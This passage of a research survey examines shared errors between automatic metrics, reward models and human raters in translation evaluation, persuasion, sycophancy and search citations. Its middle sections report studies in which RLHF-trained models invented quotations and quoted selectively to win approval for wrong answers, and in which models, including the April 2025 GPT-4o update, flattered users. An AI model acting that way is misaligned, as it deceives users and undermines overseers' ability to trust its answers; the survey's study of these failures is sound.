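The metrics agreed more with the professionals than with the official raters when only machine systems were compared. Including human translations reversed this, because the professionals rated human work clearly above machine work and the metrics did not. This is what one would expect if metrics and official raters both undervalued human translations. The reversal appears in both language pairs, but each comparison covers about ten translations or fewer, and most of the correlations are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

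Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, measured the metrics' side of this error. They used the professionals' MQM ratings for the same competition and fitted, for each metric, the model

$$\text{metric score} = \beta_0\,m + \beta_1\,h + \gamma + \varepsilon$$

where m is 1 for a machine translation and 0 for a human one, h is the professionals' score, γ allows for differences between sentences and ε is noise. If $\beta_0$ is above zero, the metric gives machine translations more than human translations that the professionals scored equally. The unit is one standard deviation of the metric's scores.

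| Metric | What it compares the output with | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| COMET | Source and reference | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| COMET-QE | Source | 0.13 | −0.17 |

BLEU overrated machine translations the most. COMET, a learned metric, overrated them much less, and its reference-free version slightly underrated them in German. The researchers suggest that people write more varied text than machines, so a good human translation is more likely to differ from the reference. Literal wording in the references would have a similar effect.

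Kasai and colleagues also examined individual Chinese-to-English translations on which crowd workers and professionals disagreed sharply. A bilingual speaker judged a sample of them without knowing which group had liked them, and sided mostly with the professionals. In one case, the crowd workers had given a low score to a valid translation because its structure differed from the reference's: one version had "posted a video to celebrate" and the other "congratulated via video". These crowd workers had rated each output against a reference, so this may be a different problem from a preference for literal translations.

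### Raters who see the reference instead of the source

Comparing an output with a reference lets people rate translations without knowing the source language, but it can lead them to penalize correct translations and miss errors. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected". The proposal could be either man's. If the target language forces the translator to choose and the reference makes it Mohan's, a rater who sees only the reference will mark down an output that makes it Ravi's, although the source allows both. The rater also can't tell when an output repeats an error in the reference.

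Researchers disagree about whether raters also reward mere similarity of wording. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested this with 100 machine translations from Chinese to English, each with four professional references. Twenty English speakers, all translators or researchers in related fields, worked in four groups of five. Each group saw the same translations with a different reference and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed. Five other people, who knew Chinese, scored the translations against the source.

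Pairs of raters agreed slightly more when they had the same reference than when they had different ones (average kappa was 0.197 against 0.163, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. The output "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 when raters saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when they saw "However, not everything is up to you to decide". Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters, and advised campaigns to have people compare outputs with the source.

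Part of this effect may not be bias. "Not everything is up to you" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control", so a rater who gave a low score for shared meaning was partly right. The researchers also chose the 100 sentences whose references differed most in similarity to the output, so any effect should be smaller on ordinary text.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-analyzed the earlier study's data and rejected its conclusion. They found several errors in its calculations that made the confidence intervals too narrow. After they corrected these errors, the intervals for same-reference and different-reference pairs overlapped. Individual raters with the same reference also differed in their average scores by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest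 groups, so some groups might just have contained stricter raters. In a new study with crowd workers, whose consistency they checked, they again found no significant evidence of bias.

The re-analysis shows that the 2016 data do not prove a strong bias, but it does not show that there was no bias. Overlapping intervals are compatible with a small effect, and 0.97 and 0.76 are not directly comparable, because an average over five people should vary less than one person's average. If raters differed only in strictness, and as widely as in the most varied group, the averages of four five-person groups would typically span about 0.4 points. The observed span was nearly twice that, so the references may have had some influence.

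The raters did not respond to the references as BLEU did. With the fourth reference, the average rating was the highest, at 2.74, but the BLEU score was the lowest, at 0.106. The first reference had the lowest rating and the second-highest BLEU score. Four references are too few to establish a pattern, but a shared shortcut should have moved ratings and BLEU scores in the same direction.

### A claim of human parity

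A case from the 2019 WMT competition is closer to an error shared by metrics and raters. In the official German-to-English results, the ratings of several machine systems did not differ significantly from those of a human translation. Raters had scored the human and machine translations against a second human translation, the reference. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, suspected that the human translation had lost points for differing from the reference.

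Toral used BLEU to measure similarity to the reference. The best machine system's output scored 35.9, and the human translation scored 21.9. Two translators and one non-translator with advanced German then compared all three texts, 317 sentences in total, with the source and surrounding context in view. The table shows how often each person preferred the human translation to the machine's, leaving out ties.

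| Rater | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Translator 1 | 46% | 34% |
| Translator 2 | 57% | 35% |
| Non-translator | 19% | 66% |

Both translators also preferred the human translation to the reference. BLEU had scored the machine well above a translation that professionals found better, and the official raters had rated the two as equal. Toral concluded that reference bias had probably contributed to the parity claim.

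But the reference isn't the only difference between the new ratings and the official ones. Toral's raters saw more context and ranked the translations side by side, and two of them were professionals. The non-translator had the source too and still strongly preferred the machine translation. One person is little evidence, but this preference fits the crowd results from 2020. In the Chinese-to-English part of that campaign, crowd workers who rated against a reference put the second human translation last of nine, although MQM put it above every machine system. Crowd workers who saw the source put it only seventh of ten, which suggests that removing the reference does little good if the raters can't recognize a good translation.

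Not every parity claim failed. For English to German, where raters had worked from the source all along, Toral's translators found no significant difference between the human and the machine translation.

### How much learned metrics depend on the reference

Many learned metrics read both the source and the reference, so in principle they can notice when the reference is misleading. In August 2026 Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal tested which of the two inputs has more effect on the score. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions. For each translation g, with source s and reference r, they calculated the metric's score M three times: with the correct inputs, with the source of another example (s′), and with the reference of another example (r′). They then compared the two losses:

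$$\text{ratio} = \frac{M(s,g,r)-M(s,g,r')}{M(s,g,r)-M(s',g,r)}$$

A metric that relied mainly on the source would have a ratio well below 1. If g is paired with the wrong source, it is no longer a translation of that source, but the wrong reference doesn't change how good a translation it is.

| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
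| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET's score barely changed when the source was unrelated to the translation, but fell by half when only the reference was wrong. The reference had the larger effect in 99.5% of the examples. Newer metrics have reduced this problem without removing it. XCOMET-XXL, which was trained to detect errors, relies on the source far more than COMET does. With MetricX-24, the predecessor of the MetricX-25 described earlier, a wrong reference lowered the score 1.7 times as much as a wrong source for translations into English, but the two had about the same effect for translations out of English.

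The test uses references for entirely different sentences, a far cruder fault than those normally found in evaluation campaigns, and a metric may sensibly give a good reference a lot of weight. The ratio shows what drives the score, but it doesn't measure how many bad translations score well. Gain and colleagues also did not test human raters.

LLM judges can have a similar weakness. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Xu Huang's group in which GPT-3.5, an old model, ranked systems slightly less accurately with both the source and the reference (0.876) than with the reference alone (0.891). They argue that developers should not remove the source because of this, since that would hide the judge's inability to use it.

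### When the reference itself is wrong

Dependence on the reference matters more as references become less reliable compared with the outputs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, November 2026) collected the results of the WMT campaigns in which professionals rated both references and machine outputs under MQM. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none in 2024.

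| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human reference | Segments of the reference with an error |
|---|---|---|
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% and 48% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

Human translations therefore no longer have the clear lead that professionals found in 2020. Over the three years, annotators marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of a reference's segments. Some of this variation comes from how strict the annotators were, since the campaigns with the most errors in the references also had the most in the machine outputs. Many of the errors are minor, but a system can now lose points for translating better than the reference.

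The REBEAL benchmark tests how metrics respond to a faulty reference. Kim and colleagues took professionally corrected translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean as references and damaged them in seven ways. They added typos, left fragments untranslated, substituted a reference in another language, substituted a neighboring sentence, added a neighboring sentence, reversed a statement's meaning or swapped names. They then scored the same output against the clean and the damaged reference. The violation rate is the share of cases in which the output scored higher against the damaged one.

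| Metric | Violation rate, swapped names | Highest rate for any other damage |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 6% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 5% |
| UniTE | 65% | 6% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 27% | 12% |
| MetricX-24 | 23% | 14% |

Swapped names caused problems for every kind of metric, from character matching to the strongest learned metrics. In texts with the fewest names to swap, the rates for XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 rose to 38% and 30%. This matters because 87% of the real reference segments with a wrong name contain only one wrong name. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, swapped names also reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs for chrF and up to 3 for the two best metrics.

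These rates are probably too high. chrF scored outputs 43 points higher on average when the names in the reference were swapped, but replacing a correct name with a wrong one should leave character overlap unchanged or lower it slightly. A possible explanation is that other words in the references changed too. In the German example that the researchers print, the clean reference means "When it is charged, I have a running time of about 4 hours", while the version with the swapped name means roughly "Weber charged, it lasts around 4 hours". If this happened often, some damaged references may have been closer to the output for reasons unrelated to names, which could have raised the rates for the learned metrics too.

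The researchers also looked for the effect in naturally occurring errors, using the two German references from 2024. They treated one as the output and kept the 288 segments in which it had no marked errors. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the other reference was also clean and 52.2 where the other reference had an error. But a metric that doesn't use a reference also scored the second set lower, so those sentences may have been harder.

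People had no such difficulty when they could see the source. For each language, two native speakers compared 300 pairs of clean and damaged references, with the English source in view and the order randomized. They preferred the clean version in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties. Many of these choices were easy because anyone can spot typos or a sentence in the wrong language, but a swapped name is harder to catch. One of the researchers' examples replaces "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" with "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited". Both sentences read well, so a rater without the source would have to guess which is right, and one who had the damaged reference instead would probably mark down the correct translation.

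REBEAL has no raters who worked without the source, so it doesn't measure how often such raters would miss the same error as a metric. It also tests a good output against a bad reference, so its results can't include a translation error that both miss. The most direct test would put the same wrong name in the output and the reference, and show both to a metric and to raters who can't see the source.

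### How campaigns collect ratings now

WMT has largely moved away from the conditions that produced the old rankings. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the platform that the 2026 campaign uses for human evaluation. The platform supports single scores from 0 to 100, MQM and Error Span Annotation. Raters can see the source text of a whole document at once and compare several translations side by side, and organizers can add tutorials and attention checks. The 2025 campaign had 158 annotators working over two months.

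Most research papers are written without these resources. Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that 55 reported no human evaluation, so readers of those papers have only the metrics to rely on.

One option on the platform saves raters time but could create new errors that they share with a metric. A metric that needs no reference first marks suspected errors, and the rater then corrects those marks. The rater has the source and can add errors that the metric missed. But a rater who mostly checks the suggested marks may read the unmarked text less carefully, and so could also miss a wrong name that the metric didn't mark.

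## Answers that convince or please the reader without being right

Readers who don't know the answer to a question have to judge a reply by other things, such as how good its argument sounds, how confident it sounds, or whether it agrees with what they already believe. Any of these can raise the rating of a wrong answer. The automatic signals for such answers are mostly reward models and developers' internal tests, which don't compare the answer with a reference. A reward model learns from people's choices and may learn their mistakes too, so it should be more likely than ROUGE or BLEU to fail to catch the same errors as human raters.

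### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested this idea with three separate measures of an answer.

- **Truth** is whether the answer agrees with the key.
- **Human approval** is whether a rater with limited time accepts it.
- **Training reward** is a reward model's prediction of human approval.

If raters and the reward model have the same weaknesses, training a model for higher reward may also increase raters' approval without making its answers correct more often.

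The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options for each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They taught Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to imitate example arguments, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. They ran the reinforcement learning separately with two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

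Thirty-five raters then judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after this training. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers had hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially anyone who agreed with the model blindly. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, but didn't know which version of the model had written the answer. They had three minutes to say how confident they were that the model was right, and any confidence above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

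| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

The share of right answers barely changed. The false positive rates compare the two versions of the model only on questions that both got wrong. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance, partly because "I'm not sure" counted as an error when the answer was right.

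These figures also give a rough split of the extra errors between wrong answers that raters accepted and right answers that they rejected. If the share of right answers stayed the same, the increase in accepted wrong answers is half the sum of the increases in approval and errors. For the task-specific reward model, this is (6.0 + 15.6)/2, or 10.8 per 100 answers. The other 4.8 extra errors were right answers that raters now rejected. For the general reward model, raters accepted 8.4 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about one fewer right answer. So the task-specific training made it harder for raters both to spot wrong answers and to recognize right ones.

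The raters used the full three minutes for both versions, so they were not trying less hard. Error rates rose for 71% of them with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, which means the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

As a control, the researchers trained a model with the answer key itself as the reward. This model gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. Its arguments were often unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". The imperfect reward was therefore an important cause of the effect.

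### What the persuasive wrong answers contained

The raters also explained their verdicts in writing. Wen and colleagues used these comments to work out why the trained model's wrong answers were so convincing.

Both versions of the model invented evidence, but before training, that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with long made-up quotations about economic gains in Britain and Australia. The rater agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also quoted selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. They were robots, but the model picked out lines that made them seem like aliens, and the rater accepted these as the evidence needed.

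The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, it usually stuck to one side, and its logical errors were subtler.

The three-minute time limit probably made selective quotation especially effective. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In three minutes a rater can check whether a quotation appears in the story, but may not have time to read enough to see that other parts contradict it.

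False statements are still a common tactic. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a person or a language model tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer. False statements occurred in 51% of the models' conversations and 49% of the humans'. Technically true but misleading statements occurred in 37% of the models' conversations and 25% of the humans'. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, so checking individual facts might expose most of the dishonest arguments. But the count of 51 is rough, because the judges who labeled the statements agreed only weakly on which were misleading. Unlike the model in the 2024 experiment, these persuaders had an assigned position to defend.

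### The reward model couldn't read the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could not check whether it was true. The model being trained saw only the first part of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. In a check the critics ran, GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it could rarely learn to answer correctly.

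Readers of the original paper could easily have missed this. An appendix table doesn't list the passage among the reward models' inputs, but it also doesn't list it for the model being trained, which did receive part of it.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, accuracy rose to about 70%, along with the reward. They concluded that the reported effects were probably much too large.

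Chandna and colleagues' results don't fully support their explanation. They attribute the rise in reward at the expense of accuracy entirely to the missing text. But when they kept the new model and prompts and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance and this pattern did not return. The missing text explains why the model could not improve, but the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. The new prompts describe a checker that marks which quotations occur in the story, and that alone would discourage invented evidence.

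The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's wrong answers would be. A more accurate model would make fewer errors that both the metric and the raters miss, even if raters remained just as easy to fool. If raters accepted 70% of wrong answers, a model that is right half the time would fool them on 35 questions in 100, and one that is right 70% of the time would fool them on 21.

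According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers answered that limited information was part of the design, because people judging under realistic conditions can't check long documents either. This fairly describes the original raters, who had the passage but no time to read it. It may also explain why the reward model and the raters erred together, since both had to judge mainly from the argument.

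The criticism doesn't change the finding that human raters, with the passage in front of them, accepted far more wrong answers after the training than before. But the experiment doesn't show that a well-built training process would have the same effect, or one of similar size. The other half of the study, on computer programs, had milder versions of the same problems.

### Explanations mislead both people and automatic judges

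*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether adding an explanation makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. It measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This can be much lower than the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and a person accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, the false positive rate is 50%, but false trust is 12.5%, because 10 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong.

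People accepted more answers when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation argued only in favor of the answer. It was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer, so explanations don't have to mislead.

Automatic judges have a similar weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested five prompt changes on ten models that judge answers to questions about images. The best two told the judge to decide conservatively or to answer the question itself first. They increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, respectively, compared with showing the explanation without such an instruction. The benefit varied a lot between judges. The conservative instruction improved Gemma 3-12B by 22.7 percentage points but made InternVL3.5-8B slightly worse.

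The two studies show that people and automatic judges can each be misled in this way. Because the studies used different questions and explanations, they don't show how often both would accept the same wrong answer.

### A confident tone hides factual errors

An answer can also gain credibility from its tone alone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions in different tones. They instructed the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" in some cases and "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in others. The raters couldn't see these instructions.

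Separate groups of crowd workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, looked for errors, and rated how assertive the answers sounded. The error group was instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
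|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowd found errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of their rate in assertive ones. The cautious answers did contain fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

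The researchers' percentages appear to come from only about 60 answers for each tone, which would mean 12, 6 and 14 answers with errors. The difference between 12 and 14 could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that an assertive tone made the models less accurate. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be chance. But the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

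Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises scores, because good answers may simply sound more confident. Refusals may also account for some of the correlation. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier part of the study, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other error, and much more than factual errors.

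Hosking and colleagues did not test an automatic metric, so their study does not show that metrics and human raters make the same error. But a reward model trained on such human scores could easily learn to favor assertiveness. The researchers found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. It sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They called this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways.

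### Flattery and deserved agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter its users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people and a reward model prefer sycophantic answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The replies were either a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, or a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

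The reward model, which Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, scored the agreeing reply above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers compared only the explained corrections with the agreeing replies. They also usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

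The 95% figure probably reflects the lack of explanation in the plain corrections as much as the flattery in the agreeing replies. The researchers also generated 4,096 versions of each agreeing reply and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest, but they did not do this for the explained corrections. The experiment therefore tested the reward model and the crowd workers on unusually persuasive falsehoods, and ordinary ones may fool them less.

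The measure of difficulty also makes errors in the reward model more likely to appear. A misconception counted as hard if Claude 2 rated it likely to be true, so a reward model from the same developer might well misjudge it too. The decline among crowd workers is more informative. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to prefer replies that agreed with them, but they couldn't look anything up. Sharma and colleagues reported the two sets of preferences separately, so their results don't show how often the reward model and the crowd workers chose the same false reply.

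In an analysis of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowd workers' preferences, agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. Agreeing with users is often the correct response, because they are often right.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They had a language model grade whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more strongly with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less strongly. Community Alignment, the third dataset in the table, contains the preferences of people in five countries.

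| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people favored agreement much more when the factual claim was valid than when the moral or personal claim was invalid, so much of the pattern that Sharma and colleagues found may have been a preference for deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, where the users themselves vote, people favored agreement most when a claim about morals or relationships was invalid. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to support users' bad judgments about their own lives.

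These figures depend on the automatic grader, which matched the majority of human labels in 275 of 299 test cases. Some groups of claims may also be small, since the researchers' cut-off was only 100 comparisons. Even so, the differences between the datasets are a good reason not to say that human raters always reward sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's internal tests and a user trial both failed to stop a flattering update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, also endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

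OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the checks had found before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on tests by internal experts | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |

The expert testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its release process did not test for sycophancy. It had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague unease, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well.

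By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from usage data, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The user trial also measured these ratings, along with direct comparisons and usage patterns. It therefore partly tested the model on the same kind of feedback that training had rewarded, which made it poorly suited to revealing a fault in that feedback.

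The offline evaluations, by contrast, failed because they didn't measure flattery. A more flattering model could therefore pass them as easily as the old one. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that flattery raised a model's score on them.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A user may honestly like a supportive reply today and be worse off later for following it, so tracking use over time is a better check than an immediate rating. But OpenAI made the judgment itself and published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many approved answers were bad.

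The company promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, could block a release even when the trial results were good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the process.
- Some updates would get an extra test phase with volunteer users.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.

OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The first of these changes addresses the April decision most directly, because it allows a few experts' doubts to outweigh an internal score and a trial that users liked.

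### Newer models still differ widely

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages they wrote to tempt a model into undeserved agreement. When given no information about the user, the models gave in to between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages, depending on the model.

Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the supposed user made every model agree with the user more often, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase. The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, they agreed with these users 34.2% of the time on average, compared with 14.0% for the most open users.

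The messages and profiles were artificial, so these rates don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The test shows that some recent models still give bad answers of this kind, but no human raters judged whether those answers were convincing.

In another experiment, the same researchers studied how an automatic judge could come to reward undeserved agreement without learning it from human votes. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using rewards from a judge that followed these guides.

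For each of 20 qualities, the researchers compared a guide that emphasized it with one that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of undeserved agreement was 39.9% with guides that emphasized the quality and 36.9% with guides that emphasized its opposite. The difference went in the same direction for all 20, but it was small, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it. When they picked 20 other qualities at random, the direction varied, so a guide's exact wording may matter more than whether it asks for something that sounds kind.

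## Answers that display sources without relying on them

Search-based AI systems look up web pages or papers before answering, then attach citations to their statements. Citations should help readers who can't judge an answer from its argument or tone, because anyone can open them. But people and LLM judges may use a citation as a shortcut, taking it as a sign of quality without opening it.

Whether a model used a source, whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. A model can write a correct answer from memory and cite an irrelevant page. It can also give a wrong answer by accurately reporting an outdated page.

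### Random documents barely changed the scores

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) presents a system that answers open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question, the system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph-length answer. It topped the task's public leaderboard. To test whether it used the passages, the researchers replaced them with random Wikipedia passages and had it answer again.

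They did this at two settings, one that made the wording more predictable and one that made it more varied. Twenty volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, chose which answer in each pair answered the question better.

| Wording | ROUGE-L, retrieved passages | ROUGE-L, random passages | Raters prefer retrieved | Raters prefer random | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More predictable | 24.42 | 24.20 | 40% (78) | 33% (64) | 27% (51) |
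| More varied | 22.62 | 22.56 | 31% (52) | 37% (63) | 32% (54) |

The researchers ran no significance test. They highlighted only differences of more than ten points, and neither preference is that large. A sign test on the choices, excluding ties, gives a p-value of roughly 0.3 in both cases. Across both cases, raters chose the answer with retrieved passages 130 times and the one with random passages 127 times. Even if every rating were independent, the true share of choices favoring retrieved passages could be from about 44% to 57%, so a small benefit from retrieval remains possible.

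The answers may have been equally good, as both ROUGE-L and the raters indicated. In a sample of 300 test questions, 81% had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could often answer from memory. But neither measure showed that the system was ignoring its documents, because the raters saw only the question and the answers, and ROUGE-L compared the answers with reference answers. Swapping the retrieved passages for random ones provided an independent check. Answers written with random passages shared 51.2% of their words with the retrieved passages, which the system had not been given, compared with 52.3% for answers written with the retrieved passages.

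Some raters also judged which answer was more factually correct, but their ratings don't consistently suggest that the retrieved documents prevented errors. They favored the answers with retrieved passages by 10 to 2 at the first setting, and the answers with random passages by 29 to 23 at the second, which had more ratings.

The leaderboard's main score could not detect the problem either. It gave an answer its ROUGE-L score if the top retrieved page matched one that human annotators had chosen, and zero otherwise. A system could therefore find the right page, write an answer without using it, and still receive full credit.

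Raters' judgments of answer quality often differed from ROUGE-L scores. Raters preferred a human-written answer to the system's by 68% to 14% at the first setting and 72% to 17% at the second. Yet the human answers scored 21.2 on ROUGE-L, below the system's 24.4 at the first setting. Answers that repeated the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two rival systems.

### Voters favored irrelevant citations too

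Krishna and colleagues' raters did not see the documents. Users of current search systems see the citations, so they could reward good ones and penalize bad ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 12,652 votes that visitors cast between March 18 and May 8, 2025, in a section of Chatbot Arena reserved for models with web search. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with the user 68% of the time when neither called a tie, so the votes were not random.

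To check the citations, the researchers sampled about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request, and downloaded the cited pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and labeled each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then added the counts to a model of the votes, which in effect estimates

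$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = q_A - q_B + b_s\Delta_s + b_i\Delta_i + b_c\Delta_c$$

where the q terms stand for the strength of the two systems, and each Δ is the normalized difference between the answers in the number of supporting, irrelevant or contradicting citations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In an otherwise even contest, one more unit of either would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

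This suggests that voters did not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones, but it doesn't prove that adding a useless link wins votes. These users preferred longer answers, which tend to contain more claims and so more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention controlling for length in this part of the analysis, and they stress that their results are correlations.

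An irrelevant citation also doesn't make an answer wrong. Some of the pages labeled irrelevant were loosely related to the claim, and some claims were inferences that went slightly beyond the page. The voter may have had good reasons to like the answer. Anyone who checked a contradicting citation should have marked the answer down, but the sample may have contained too few of these citations to show an effect.

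Voters responded to more than the number of links. With that number held constant, they favored answers citing technology sites, blogs and social media, and disfavored those citing Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or too old for questions about recent events. So some voters may have noticed which sites an answer cited, whether or not they opened the pages.

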